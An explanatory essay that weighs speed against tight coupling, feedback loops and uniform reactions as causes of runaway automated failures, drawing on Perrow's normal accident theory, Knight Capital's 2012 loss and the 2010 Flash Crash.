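# Is speed the cause of runaway automated failure? The case for tight coupling, feedback loops and uniform reactions

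## What a runaway automated failure is, and two explanations of it

A runaway automated failure is a failure in a machine or program that keeps growing or spreading after its trigger, and that the people responsible cannot stop in time. Many of the best-known cases come from financial trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion within half an hour and then recovered most of it. In August 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital almost $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, according to Chris Clearfield, a risk consultant, and James Owen Weatherall, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* (2015).

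People often blame such events on speed, because machines act in thousandths of a second and people need minutes. Critics who draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex systems think that people lose control because of how a system's parts connect and react to one another, and that speed mostly amplifies the result. Regulators who agree with the critics will want to redesign those connections, while those who blame speed will want to slow the machines down.

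### How people lose control

Control always involves a process and a person or device meant to steer it. This controller gets some information about the process, can take certain actions, and needs time to take them. A household thermostat is one such controller.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler off when the room is warmer than that and on when it is colder, so any departure from the setting shrinks. This is corrective feedback (engineers call it negative feedback). If an electrician swaps two wires, the boiler comes on when the room is too warm. When the sun warms the room to 20.5 degrees one afternoon, the boiler starts. The room keeps heating after the sun goes in, because the loop is now self-reinforcing: the extra warmth keeps the boiler on, and the boiler produces more warmth. The temperature stops rising only when heat leaks through the walls as fast as the boiler supplies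 it. A runaway failure therefore need not grow forever, but it does continue after its trigger has gone and despite attempts to stop it.

The person on the sofa has decent information, since they can feel the heat and read the display, and their dial works. Turning it down to 17, the obvious response, achieves nothing because the room is then even further above the setting. Turning it up past the room's temperature would shut the boiler off, but nobody who didn't know about the wires would try that. That leaves the switch on the boiler itself, if they think of it.

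Response time is how long people or institutions need to notice, understand and stop a failure. For the thermostat, noticing takes perhaps half an hour, understanding could take all evening, and flicking the switch takes a second, so flicking it faster would not help.

Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, defines loss of control more broadly. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he says an operator has lost effective control as soon as a system stops behaving as the operator intended, so every malfunction counts, even one that somebody corrects a moment later. A narrower definition suits runaway failures better, in which people lose control when they cannot bring a failing system back before it does serious harm. Scharre's account is still useful on the delay before correction. He also uses the example of a thermostat, which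 runs while its owner is out, so the owner learns of a fault only on coming home. Response time therefore includes the hours when nobody is looking. Scharre calls the harm that a system could do before an operator can correct it its "damage potential", which he says depends on how dangerous the task is and on the time between failure and correction.

Let R be the response time and T the time the failure takes to cause irreversible harm. Whether people keep control depends on whether R is shorter than T.

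### The speed explanation

The speed explanation is that people lose control because machines act faster than people or institutions can respond. Suppose a failure takes time T to do irreparable harm, and people need time R to respond. Making the system k times faster shortens T to T/k but leaves R unchanged, because faster hardware doesn't speed up human perception or meetings. For any such failure, a large enough k makes T/k shorter than R. The argument is simple, and much of its appeal is that it requires almost no knowledge of the system.

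The speed explanation is also old. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that because people act so slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He thought people might not understand how a machine had carried out a task until long after it had finished, when their criticism would be useless.

The best-known argument about speed in markets is *The race to zero* (Haldane, 2011), by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. It described trading platforms that could in principle execute about 40,000 trades, one after another, in the blink of an eye. Haldane argued that, for the first time in financial history, machines could trade far faster than people could intervene. He compared the stock market crash of 1987 with the Flash Crash of 2010. Algorithms amplified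 the stress in both, he said, but regulators could feasibly have headed off the 1987 crash, whereas in 2010 they might have missed their chance. He wrote in his conclusion that "Flash Crashes, like car crashes, may be more severe the greater the velocity."

Scharre extends the worry to war. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that autonomous weapons might escalate a "flash war" faster than people could control, and that war has no equivalent of the automatic pauses that halt trading when a market falls.

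In Haldane's most striking example, an employee at an American trading firm switched on an algorithm by mistake in 2003. The firm was insolvent 16 seconds later, but took 47 minutes to realise it. Sixteen seconds is very little time for even an alert supervisor to grasp what is going wrong and shut it down, which fits the speed explanation. But the algorithm would have had to run about 176 times more slowly for the firm's ruin to take as long as its discovery did. Human biology doesn't explain a delay of 47 minutes. The delay suggests that nobody at the firm was monitoring whether it was still solvent, which is a fault in how the firm had arranged its information.

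Haldane does not blame speed alone either. He also describes a trading system that has become more complex and more tightly knit, and cites Perrow for the view that these are the two essential ingredients of systemic failure. His car-crash line is about how bad a crash gets, not what starts it. Wiener's worry, too, is partly that understanding comes too late. The claim that speed alone is the cause is easier to find in casual commentary on these events than in the writers cited for it.

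### The structural explanation

The critics' argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A failure grows when its effects feed back on it, or when many systems react alike.
2. People fail to stop it because they do not understand it and have no slack, meaning spare time, capacity or substitutes to fall back on.
3. Speeding up a system without these features does not make it run away.
4. Systems with these features run away at slow speeds too.

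Conclusion: interventions should target the features before the speed.

Premise 1, the least controversial of the four, concerns why a failure grows. A report on computer-based trading by the UK's Government Office for Science, covered in Out-Law News' *Computer-based trading can cause market instability says Government report*, named "self-reinforcing feedback loops" among the things that can amplify risks in markets that use it. For the other half of the premise, Scharre argues that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in every weapon of the same type, so a whole fleet could fail at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

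Clearfield and Weatherall apply Perrow's two ideas to markets: unexpected interactions are hard to understand while they happen, and recovery is difficult when one part quickly affects the next. They add that it was a mistake to search for a culprit behind the 2010 Flash Crash, whether a large sell order or a market manipulator. They compare the market to a sandpile on which one more grain, no different from the hundreds before it, sometimes starts an avalanche because of the state the pile has reached. The analogy explains why so many similar orders had passed without trouble, but they offer no measurement of how close the market was to collapse that afternoon.

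Didier Sornette, a specialist in financial crashes, and S. von der Becke took a similar view in *Crashes and high frequency trading* (2011), a review for the UK government's Foresight project on computer trading. They argued that a crash has a local trigger, but that its underlying cause is an instability that has built up over time. They thought the danger in fast trading came mainly from many traders using strategies that push prices further in the direction they are already moving, and that no level of technology could change this.

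The critics and the speed explanation disagree over premise 3, and the two durations show why. A disturbance that dies out by itself never does irreparable harm, so there is no T to shorten. If everything in a house with a correctly wired thermostat happened a thousand times faster, the room would return to 20 degrees a thousand times sooner. But if only the boiler became a thousand times more powerful, and the sensor stayed as slow as before, the room would overheat before the sensor registered any change. Speeding up only one part can make a stable system unstable, so premise 3 can be relied on only when the parts speed up together.

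Premise 3 has a second weak spot, which is plain repetition. Sornette and von der Becke retell the case of Infinium Capital Management, whose faulty algorithm sent 2,000 to 3,000 orders a second into the oil market for a few seconds until they overwhelmed the firm's own order router. The firm lost $1 million. A program that repeats a mistake can do damage without any feedback. The harm is the cost of each mistake, times the number of mistakes per second, times R, so doubling the speed doubles the harm. Critics can fairly answer that the firm lacked a simple limit on orders, which is a lack of slack. But if every missing safeguard counts as a structural feature, premise 3 can never turn out false. It is better to restrict the premise to failures that grow by feeding on themselves or by spreading from system to system, and to concede that speed matters directly when a machine repeats an error.

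Premise 4 needs cases. One is the domestic thermostat, where the room took hours to overheat and its occupant still could not stop it. The serious candidates are administrative systems that kept doing harm for years while people complained.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the best place to intervene may not be where the failure originates. A council may know that a road is dangerous because of its bends and still find it cheaper to lower the speed limit than to straighten the road. The critics need the further premise that feedback, uniform reactions and missing slack can be changed at a reasonable cost, and that slowing a system down gives less safety for the same money.

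### Necessary, sufficient, or worse

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three claims about speed.

The claim that speed is necessary means that no failure runs away unless machines outpace people. Critics reject this claim on the basis of premise 4. Their objection is about runaway failures in general, so speed may still have been necessary in a particular event. Someone who accepts that slow systems can escape control can still agree with Haldane that a slower market in 2010 would have given regulators time to act.

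Speed is sufficient if a fast enough system will run away whatever its design. Critics deny this too, by premise 3, and some evidence supports them. The Foresight project later published a full study. The government's announcement of it, *Foresight report on computer trading shows benefits to financial markets*, reported no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made markets more volatile, only that computer-based trading could cause instability in specific circumstances. We would expect this if speed causes runaway failure only in combination with something else. But the finding is weaker evidence than it first seems, because ordinary volatility is a poor guide to rare disasters.

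The critics agree with the remaining claim, that speed makes matters worse. Their position, as an article on Wiener in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) puts it, is that it is "not only speed" that makes people lose control of their technologies. Clearfield and Weatherall themselves say that fast trading allows problems to develop before operators can respond. "Worse" can mean more severe, as in Haldane's car crash, or more frequent, which also concerns Sornette and von der Becke. They note that a flash crash happened in May 1962, long before high-speed trading, and ask the reader to imagine the market of 1962 as a film run so fast that each trading day takes a second. One crash a year then becomes one every four minutes. They call this reasoning naive, and it is, but they still expect fast trading to bring more crashes per calendar year.

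Speed can also make a failure harder to stop, so even if speed only amplifies failures, it matters more than that phrase suggests. Suppose a loop would do irreparable harm in an hour, and the staff need ten minutes to understand it and shut it down. If the same loop runs ten times faster, it does that harm in six minutes. The feedback and the staff's knowledge are unchanged, but the staff can no longer stop the failure in time.

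## Perrow's theory of accidents: interactive complexity and tight coupling

Most of the structural explanation goes back to Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, published in 1984 and updated in 1999. Perrow wrote it in response to a nuclear accident, and the first edition does not discuss financial markets.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

In 1979 more than half of the core of a nuclear reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Perrow's encyclopaedia article *Accidents, Normal* summarises the accident. Four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a new safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but together they interacted in ways that nobody had foreseen. Pockets of steam made accurate control room readings misleading, which the designers had not imagined could happen. The operators cut back the emergency flow of water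 to the core, as their training required, and this made matters worse. Perrow believes the whole core could have melted but for the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

The operators acted on the best reading of their instruments, and their trouble was that this reading was wrong, not that they acted too slowly. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

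Perrow called an accident "normal" if it follows from the way people have built the system, however rarely it happens. He also called it a system accident, and contrasted it with the far more common component failure accident, in which a part breaks, the damage follows in an understandable way, and somebody could have prevented it.

### Four kinds of system

A system is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that people cannot see or cannot quickly understand. In a linear system, events follow the expected order. In Perrow's account, the equipment in a linear plant is spread out, each connection and control has one purpose, and staff can see directly what is happening. In a complex plant, the equipment is close together, several parts depend on one shared connection, the controls interfere with one another, there are feedback loops, and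 staff must infer the state of the process from indirect signs.

An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to heat another is complex because a fault in either stage can show up as a strange temperature in the other.

Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two things, a phrase of Perrow's quoted in the essay *when accidents are normal*. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed and must happen in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there are few spare supplies, machines or people. Such a system can still have buffers and substitutes, but only those the designers thought of in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can usually find some when they need them, as when a university lecturer falls ill and a colleague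 takes the class.

Perrow placed more than twenty kinds of organisation and activity on a chart with these two dimensions. One example from each cell:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam: people understand a failure but cannot confine it | Nuclear power plant: people may not understand a failure, and it spreads while they try |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line: a fault is easy to see, and the work can wait | University: decisions have unexpected effects, but people can delay or reverse them |

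Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that, like the nuclear plant, are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. He thought the people who run such systems also face an organisational problem they cannot solve. Tight coupling requires central control, because the process moves fast through fixed steps and only the people at the top can see the whole of it. Complexity requires decentralised control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of several small failures that have combined unexpectedly. An organisation can hardly tell its operators both to follow orders instantly and to use their own judgement. Perrow found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, which designers and managers prefer anyway. He saw no clear solution except to redesign the systems, which would make them much less efficient, and he thought some should be abandoned.

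### Is "coupling, not speed" a real contrast?

Time is part of what Perrow means by tight coupling. The first characteristic on his list is that delays in processing are not possible, and he describes tightly coupled processes as "fast and invariant". AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the book on a US government patient safety site, calls them "intrinsically time-dependent", meaning that once started, they have to finish within a certain period. His idea of complexity also involves time, since he describes complex interactions as "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible", in a passage that Bo Hee Min and Christian Borch quote in a study of automated trading.

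Complexity lengthens R, the time people need to respond, and tight coupling shortens T, the time a failure takes to do irreparable harm. So someone who blames coupling rather than speed is still partly blaming a shortage of time.

It is still useful to distinguish slack, which is how long a step can wait, from pace, which is how quickly one step follows another when nothing holds it up. Perrow's chart classes bread-making as tightly coupled, although it is slow. Dough takes hours to rise, but a baker cannot leave it half-risen over a weekend. By contrast, a computer copying files to a backup disk performs thousands of operations a second, yet its owner can pause it for a week.

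Systems can also gain or lose slack while their pace stays the same. Perrow says that air traffic control became somewhat less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow routes became feasible, a change that did not require slower aircraft. *Going Solid*, a paper on patient safety, describes the opposite change. Modern management made hospitals more efficient by removing the spare capacity that used to absorb a rush of patients, until activity in one area could depend critically on a small event in a distant one.

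A small calculation shows how slack and pace combine. Suppose that a failure has to pass through n steps before it does irreparable harm, that each step takes a time p, and that people can hold up each step for a time s. Then

T = n × (p + s)

With ten steps of one minute each, and five minutes of slack at each step, T is an hour. If the machines become sixty times faster, T falls only to about 50 minutes, because the slack does not shrink. Without slack, the same speedup cuts T from ten minutes to ten seconds. Slack therefore gives people a minimum amount of time however fast the machines run. Speed matters most in systems without slack, where T depends on pace alone, and these are the systems that are dangerous according to the structural explanation.

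This minimum holds only if slack is a fixed waiting time, such as a rule that a person must approve each step. Often slack is a stock, such as spare hospital beds. A hospital with 20 spare beds that admits four more patients an hour than it discharges will be full in five hours. At forty more an hour, it will be full in half an hour. A faster pace can make a loosely coupled system tightly coupled without any change to its design.

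### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, is a good case for testing these ideas because its regulator documented the failure closely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of them.

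The trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature of its order router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones for the market, and a counter stopped Power Peg once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work.

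When the scheme started on 1 August, orders carrying the old switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, the server kept sending orders after the customers had all their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Seven years earlier, Knight had cut what the previous section called a corrective feedback loop and had not noticed. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and a $3.15 billion short position in others (shares it had sold but did not own), and lost more than $460 million.

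The staff had a chance to prevent the failure. From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9.30, so the warning period was about twice as long as the failure. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

When trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring tool did not show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from.

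The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so incoming orders now triggered Power Peg there too.

Much of this resembles Three Mile Island. Leaving the old code, moving the counter and reusing the switch each looked harmless, and they happened years apart. They interacted because of the missed server. Removing the new software, the natural response to a bad release, made things worse. But the people at Knight had far more slack than a reactor crew. They had an hour and a half before the opening, and they could have disconnected the router at any moment during the 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so.

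The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second, before any person could react. An automatic link between the limit and the router could have reacted in about that time, and the SEC faulted Knight for having no such firm-wide link.

The SEC (2013) nevertheless wrote near the start of its order that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", but only "in the absence of appropriate controls". Andrew Ceresney, co-director of its enforcement division, also mentioned the rapid pace of trading when he explained why brokers must meet high standards, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. But the SEC did not charge Knight with trading too fast. Nearly all of its charges concerned missing controls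 and inadequate reviews, and it said that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC had brought under its rule on access to markets.

Speed still explains the size of the loss, because Knight's router was repeating a mistake. If the router had traded ten times more slowly and the staff had taken the same 45 minutes, the loss would have been closer to $46 million, assuming losses shrink in proportion. Knight, which a competitor soon acquired, might have survived that loss.

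Knight is an imperfect example of a normal accident by Perrow's standard, because he says that in the purest cases nobody did anything seriously wrong. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, and had responded with fixes for that problem instead of a general review of its controls.

### Well-run firms and an unstable market

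The Knight case suggests an old objection to Perrow, that well-run organisations do manage dangerous technology safely. Researchers on high-reliability organisations study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous work with long records of few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe list five habits of such organisations. Members look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from mishaps, and in a crisis defer to whoever has the expertise, whatever their rank. The last habit is an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. According to *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, this research favours structures in which authority can be central or local depending on the situation.

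Perrow was not persuaded. He cites Scott Sagan, who used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Perrow's opponents can reply that none of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear war. Many safety researchers take positions in between. The systems engineer Nancy Leveson, for instance, studies the same features as Perrow but, according to *High reliability organizations*, is more confident that better engineering and organisation can help.

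Trading firms are a harder test of high-reliability research than aircraft carriers because they compete for profits. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drew on 189 interviews they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also spent time at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies. They argue that automated markets have both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. US shares trade on 13 national exchanges and more than 40 other venues, and trading programs react to one another's orders across them, the fastest within millionths of a second or less.

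Tyler Capital had gone further with high-reliability practices than other firms Min and Borch met. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables through which the firm monitored its orders on a Chicago exchange. The cables' operator had kept them far apart so that one accident would not break both. Trading continued because the firm's server stood beside the exchange's computers, but the staff could no longer watch it closely. They followed a prepared procedure, tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it was not good enough, and used a "kill switch" to withdraw from the market. Min and Borch regard this as a model response, though it took almost 30 minutes. They add that the staff would probably have reacted much faster to a critical failure. Still, half an hour is a long time in a market where Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, and they conclude that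 good organisation may need a good deal of automatic support.

They also find, more troublingly, that prudence inside each firm can make the whole market less stable. Many firms use stop-loss orders, which sell a holding automatically once its losses reach a set level. The sale protects the firm but pushes the price down, which may trigger another firm's stop-loss order, and so on. Because the orders stay hidden until they trigger, no firm can foresee the chain of sales. Firms also compare fast price data from each exchange with a slower public feed, and pause trading when the two differ. Many firms paused at about the same time in the 2010 Flash Crash, though regulators doubted that these pauses played a dominant part.

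The interviews and fieldwork are good evidence of how firms manage risk, but they cannot show what happens to prices when many firms do the same thing. Min and Borch's account of prices relies on the logic of the mechanism and on other people's studies of a few crashes, mainly the one in 2010. If they are right, the high-reliability objection has a gap, because nobody runs a market the way a captain runs an aircraft carrier, and so nobody can practise the five habits on the market's behalf.

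### Measuring complexity and coupling

Complexity and tight coupling are easy to find in a system that has just failed but harder to measure beforehand, and a theory that can only be applied afterwards doesn't predict much. Perrow's complaint about accident investigators also applies to his own theory. When they find conditions A and B at the scene, they blame A and B without checking the plants that have both conditions and no accident.

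Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that few people had tested the theory since 1984 and set out to test it. His *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) compared 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. It treated resource availability as an organisational factor connected with coupling, and found a statistically significant relationship between resource availability and reliability (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about once in a hundred times).

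This result gives Perrow some support, which is more than most theories of disaster have. But nearly any theory of safety would predict that a refinery short of resources is less reliable, since it will probably also spend less on maintenance and training. The result also doesn't show how much slack matters compared with pace.

Coupling can also change quickly. *Disaster Dynamics* (2002) contrasts Perrow, who treated it as a fixed feature of a system, with Weick and others, who think that people's vulnerability to small breakdowns can change quickly. In *Going Solid*, for example, the same hospital is loosely coupled on a quiet night and tightly coupled when every bed is full. A chart that gives each industry a single position cannot show these changes.

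Perrow found that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Before 1 January 2000, they feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off a chain of failures. Engineers repaired many of the computers in time, but Perrow noted that the failures that did occur stayed isolated: a broken cash machine or traffic light did not bring down other systems. He concluded that his theory suits single systems with fixed connections, such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft, better than the loose connections between such systems.

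### Accidents that somebody saw coming

Another objection is that many disasters have causes that people already understood. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, a timing error in the software made the system less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but nobody treated it as urgent because they did not expect operators to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. The study concludes that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, despite the complexity and tight coupling, because people understood the cause and had a fix. It attributes the accident to the distance between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software.

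The Patriot case also fits the speed explanation poorly. An incoming missile leaves very little time to respond, but the error had been growing for as long as the computer had been running, and a restart at any convenient moment would have removed it.

Perrow can accept the case and keep most of his theory, because he never claimed that most accidents are system accidents. In *Accidents, Normal* he also attributes the Challenger space shuttle accident, the gas leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large and avoidable mistakes. But his theory then explains rather few of the disasters that people usually mention alongside it.

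In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) applied Perrow's framework to AI systems. They argued that these systems were already highly complex and would become tightly coupled as they spread and different algorithms interacted directly, so a normal accident was only a matter of time. The forecast is hard to test because it has no date. The step from interaction to tight coupling is weaker, because systems can interact without being tightly coupled. Two programs that exchange messages through an inbox that somebody checks every morning interact a good deal, but either can wait for the other. Likewise, how tightly coupled a group of AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) is depends on whether one agent's mistake can sit harmlessly before another acts on it.

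In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) drew almost the opposite lesson for AI developers from past disasters. They write about AI systems in general, not agents specifically, and they count the people and organisations around a model as part of the system. They argue that disasters are commonly but wrongly attributed to unforeseeable interactions in complex systems. At Chernobyl, Bhopal and Three Mile Island, they say, people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. On this view, a company that wants to avoid an AI disaster should worry about rushed work, bad incentives and staff who are afraid to report bad news.

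Three Mile Island is cited in this argument both as Perrow's central example of an accident nobody foresaw and as a case in which the hazards were well known. Both descriptions can be true, because three of the four failures had happened before, but people did not know what would happen when all four occurred together. Kroll and colleagues themselves follow Perrow when they write that accidents can happen even though every component works as intended. The practical question is how often dealing with a known hazard in time would have prevented the combination. At Knight it probably would have, since a second technician could have noticed that a server was missing the new code without understanding Power Peg.

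### The financial crisis of 2008

Perrow also rejected the use of his theory to explain the mortgage meltdown. Palmer and Maher (2010) argued in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* that American finance had become highly complex and tightly coupled, and that an unusually high rate of mortgage defaults was the component failure that brought it down. In the same volume, Perrow (2010) agreed in *The meltdown was not an accident* that finance had these features but denied that they had caused the crisis. He blamed senior people in finance who knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and the public to great risks and did so anyway for their own ends. He wrote that complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive.

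Perrow's denial does not apply to Knight, where nobody was deceiving anyone or stood to gain. But in his account of one very large failure, complexity and coupling increased the damage without causing it, which is the role speed usually has in the structural explanation.

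## Feedback loops and when they run away

The structural explanation attributes a failure's growth mainly to self-reinforcing feedback. Complexity and tight coupling make the failure hard to stop, but they do not make it grow.

### Two kinds of feedback

Engineers call feedback positive when it reinforces a change and negative when it counteracts one. The terms describe the direction of the response, not whether its results are good. Compound interest, for example, is positive feedback that benefits savers. Journalists and officials often write "negative feedback loop" when they mean a harmful spiral, such as falling prices that cause more selling. Engineers would call that positive feedback, and a reader who took "negative" in the engineering sense would think the market was steadying itself.

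Corrective feedback can go wrong too, usually because of a delay. A hotel guest finds the shower too cold and turns the tap towards hot. The hot water takes twenty seconds to arrive, so the guest feels no change, turns the tap further and is then scalded. Turning it back just as hard brings cold water twenty seconds later, because each correction is in the right direction but too big.

People also confuse feedback loops with one-way chains of failures, since both can spread a problem. Suppose a late train from Leeds holds up a connection at York, which holds up another at Newcastle. In a one-way chain, the delay ends with the last train. But if the driver of the Newcastle train is also due to drive the next departure from Leeds, the delay returns to where it started and can go round again. Fixing the original fault in Leeds solves the problem in the chain, though the trains further along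 still have to catch up. In the loop, a controller may get the Leeds train running on time in the morning and find it late again in the afternoon.

A chain of events can also branch. If every late train delays two others, the number of newly late trains doubles at each step, even if no delay returns to the train that started it. Across the railway as a whole, lateness then causes more lateness, and the arithmetic is the same as for a loop. The average number of further events that one event triggers is called the branching ratio, and researchers have tried to measure it in financial markets.

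### The threshold

Suppose that an investor sells £1 million of shares. The sale lowers the price enough to set off £0.8 million of automatic selling by other investors, which sets off another £0.64 million, and so on. The size of each round divided by the size of the round before is the loop gain, g, which here is 0.8. For a shock of size 1, the total is

S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying everything by g gives

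gS = g + g² + g³ + …

The second line contains every term of the first except the 1. Subtracting it leaves S − gS = 1, so

S = 1/(1 − g)

With a gain of 0.8, the total is 5 times the original sale, so the £1 million sale leads to £5 million of selling in all. The formula holds only when g is below 1, because otherwise the rounds don't shrink towards zero. At exactly 1, every round is as large as the last and the total grows at a steady rate. At 1.2, the first ten rounds add up to about 26 times the original sale, and the first twenty to about 187 times.

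| Loop gain | Total effect of a shock of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

A change in gain matters far more when the gain is already close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total effect from 2 to 2.5 times the original shock, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 10 to 100 times. A system can therefore absorb shocks for years while its gain slowly rises, and anyone who checks only whether each shock died out will miss the rise.

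The formula does not contain time, so a shock of 1 with a gain of 0.8 adds up to 5 whether a round takes a day or a microsecond. The critics' premise that speeding up a system without dangerous features does not make it run away rests on this arithmetic. When the gain is above 1, speed matters a great deal. With a gain of 1.2, the size of each round grows tenfold in about 13 rounds, which is nearly two weeks if a round takes a day and 13 seconds if it takes a second. People could probably intervene within two weeks but not within 13 seconds.

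Corrective feedback has a negative gain. If a guest adjusting the shower overshoots so that each error is a fifth larger than the last, the water goes from 1 degree too cold to 1.2 degrees too hot to 1.44 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. So a loop, whether corrective or reinforcing, is unstable when the magnitude of its gain is more than 1.

Real loops eventually stop growing because the gain changes as the disturbance gets bigger. A forest fire ends when it runs out of trees or when firefighters clear a strip that it cannot cross. The gain can also rise for a while. A market may absorb a small fall in a share price because it triggers hardly any stop-loss orders, but amplify a larger fall that reaches the level at which hundreds of investors have placed theirs.

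### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account of the 2010 crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Share prices had already been falling because of the European debt crisis, and orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2.30 pm. These orders give the market slack, because sellers have to use them up before the price falls further.

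At 2.32 pm a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This seems cautious, because a seller who accounts for a small share of a busy market should not disturb it much.

But volume includes every resale. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold little for long. When they resold the contracts, volume rose. In its report on the findings, CNNMoney (2010) noted that the selling program responded to rising volume by sending more sell orders.

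Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands m times within a minute or so, counting the program's own sale. For every contract it sells in one minute, the program then sells another 0.09m in the next, so the loop gain is g = 0.09m. If m is 2 or 3, the gain is about 0.2 or 0.3 and the effect is small. The loop runs away if m is more than about 11.

For 14 seconds shortly after 2.45 pm, high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth in what the CFTC and SEC staff called a "hot-potato" effect. They traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. That ratio of 135 to 1 is far above the 11 to 1 at which the gain reaches 1, but it includes contracts from every seller and covers a much shorter period than the minute over which the program measured volume. The gain may have been above 1 for a moment, but these figures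 are not enough to establish whether it was.

In another loop, buyers withdrew as the E-mini's price fell, and with fewer buy orders waiting, each sale moved the price further. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2.41 pm, and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then, buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the total at the start of the day.

The fund's sales suggest that the price loop mattered more. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, or 2,700 a minute, while prices collapsed. After buyers returned, it sold the other 40,000 by about 2.51 pm. These sales ran at more than 6,000 a minute but did no visible harm, and prices rose rapidly as they took place.

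Trading halted for five seconds between the fall and the recovery. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the exchange's computers stop trading when a chain of automatic orders would carry the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, that range was six index points in either direction, or a little over half a per cent. During a halt, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but not trade. Without trades, the programs had no new prices or volumes to react to, so both loops stopped. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and when trading resumed the price steadied and soon began to recover.

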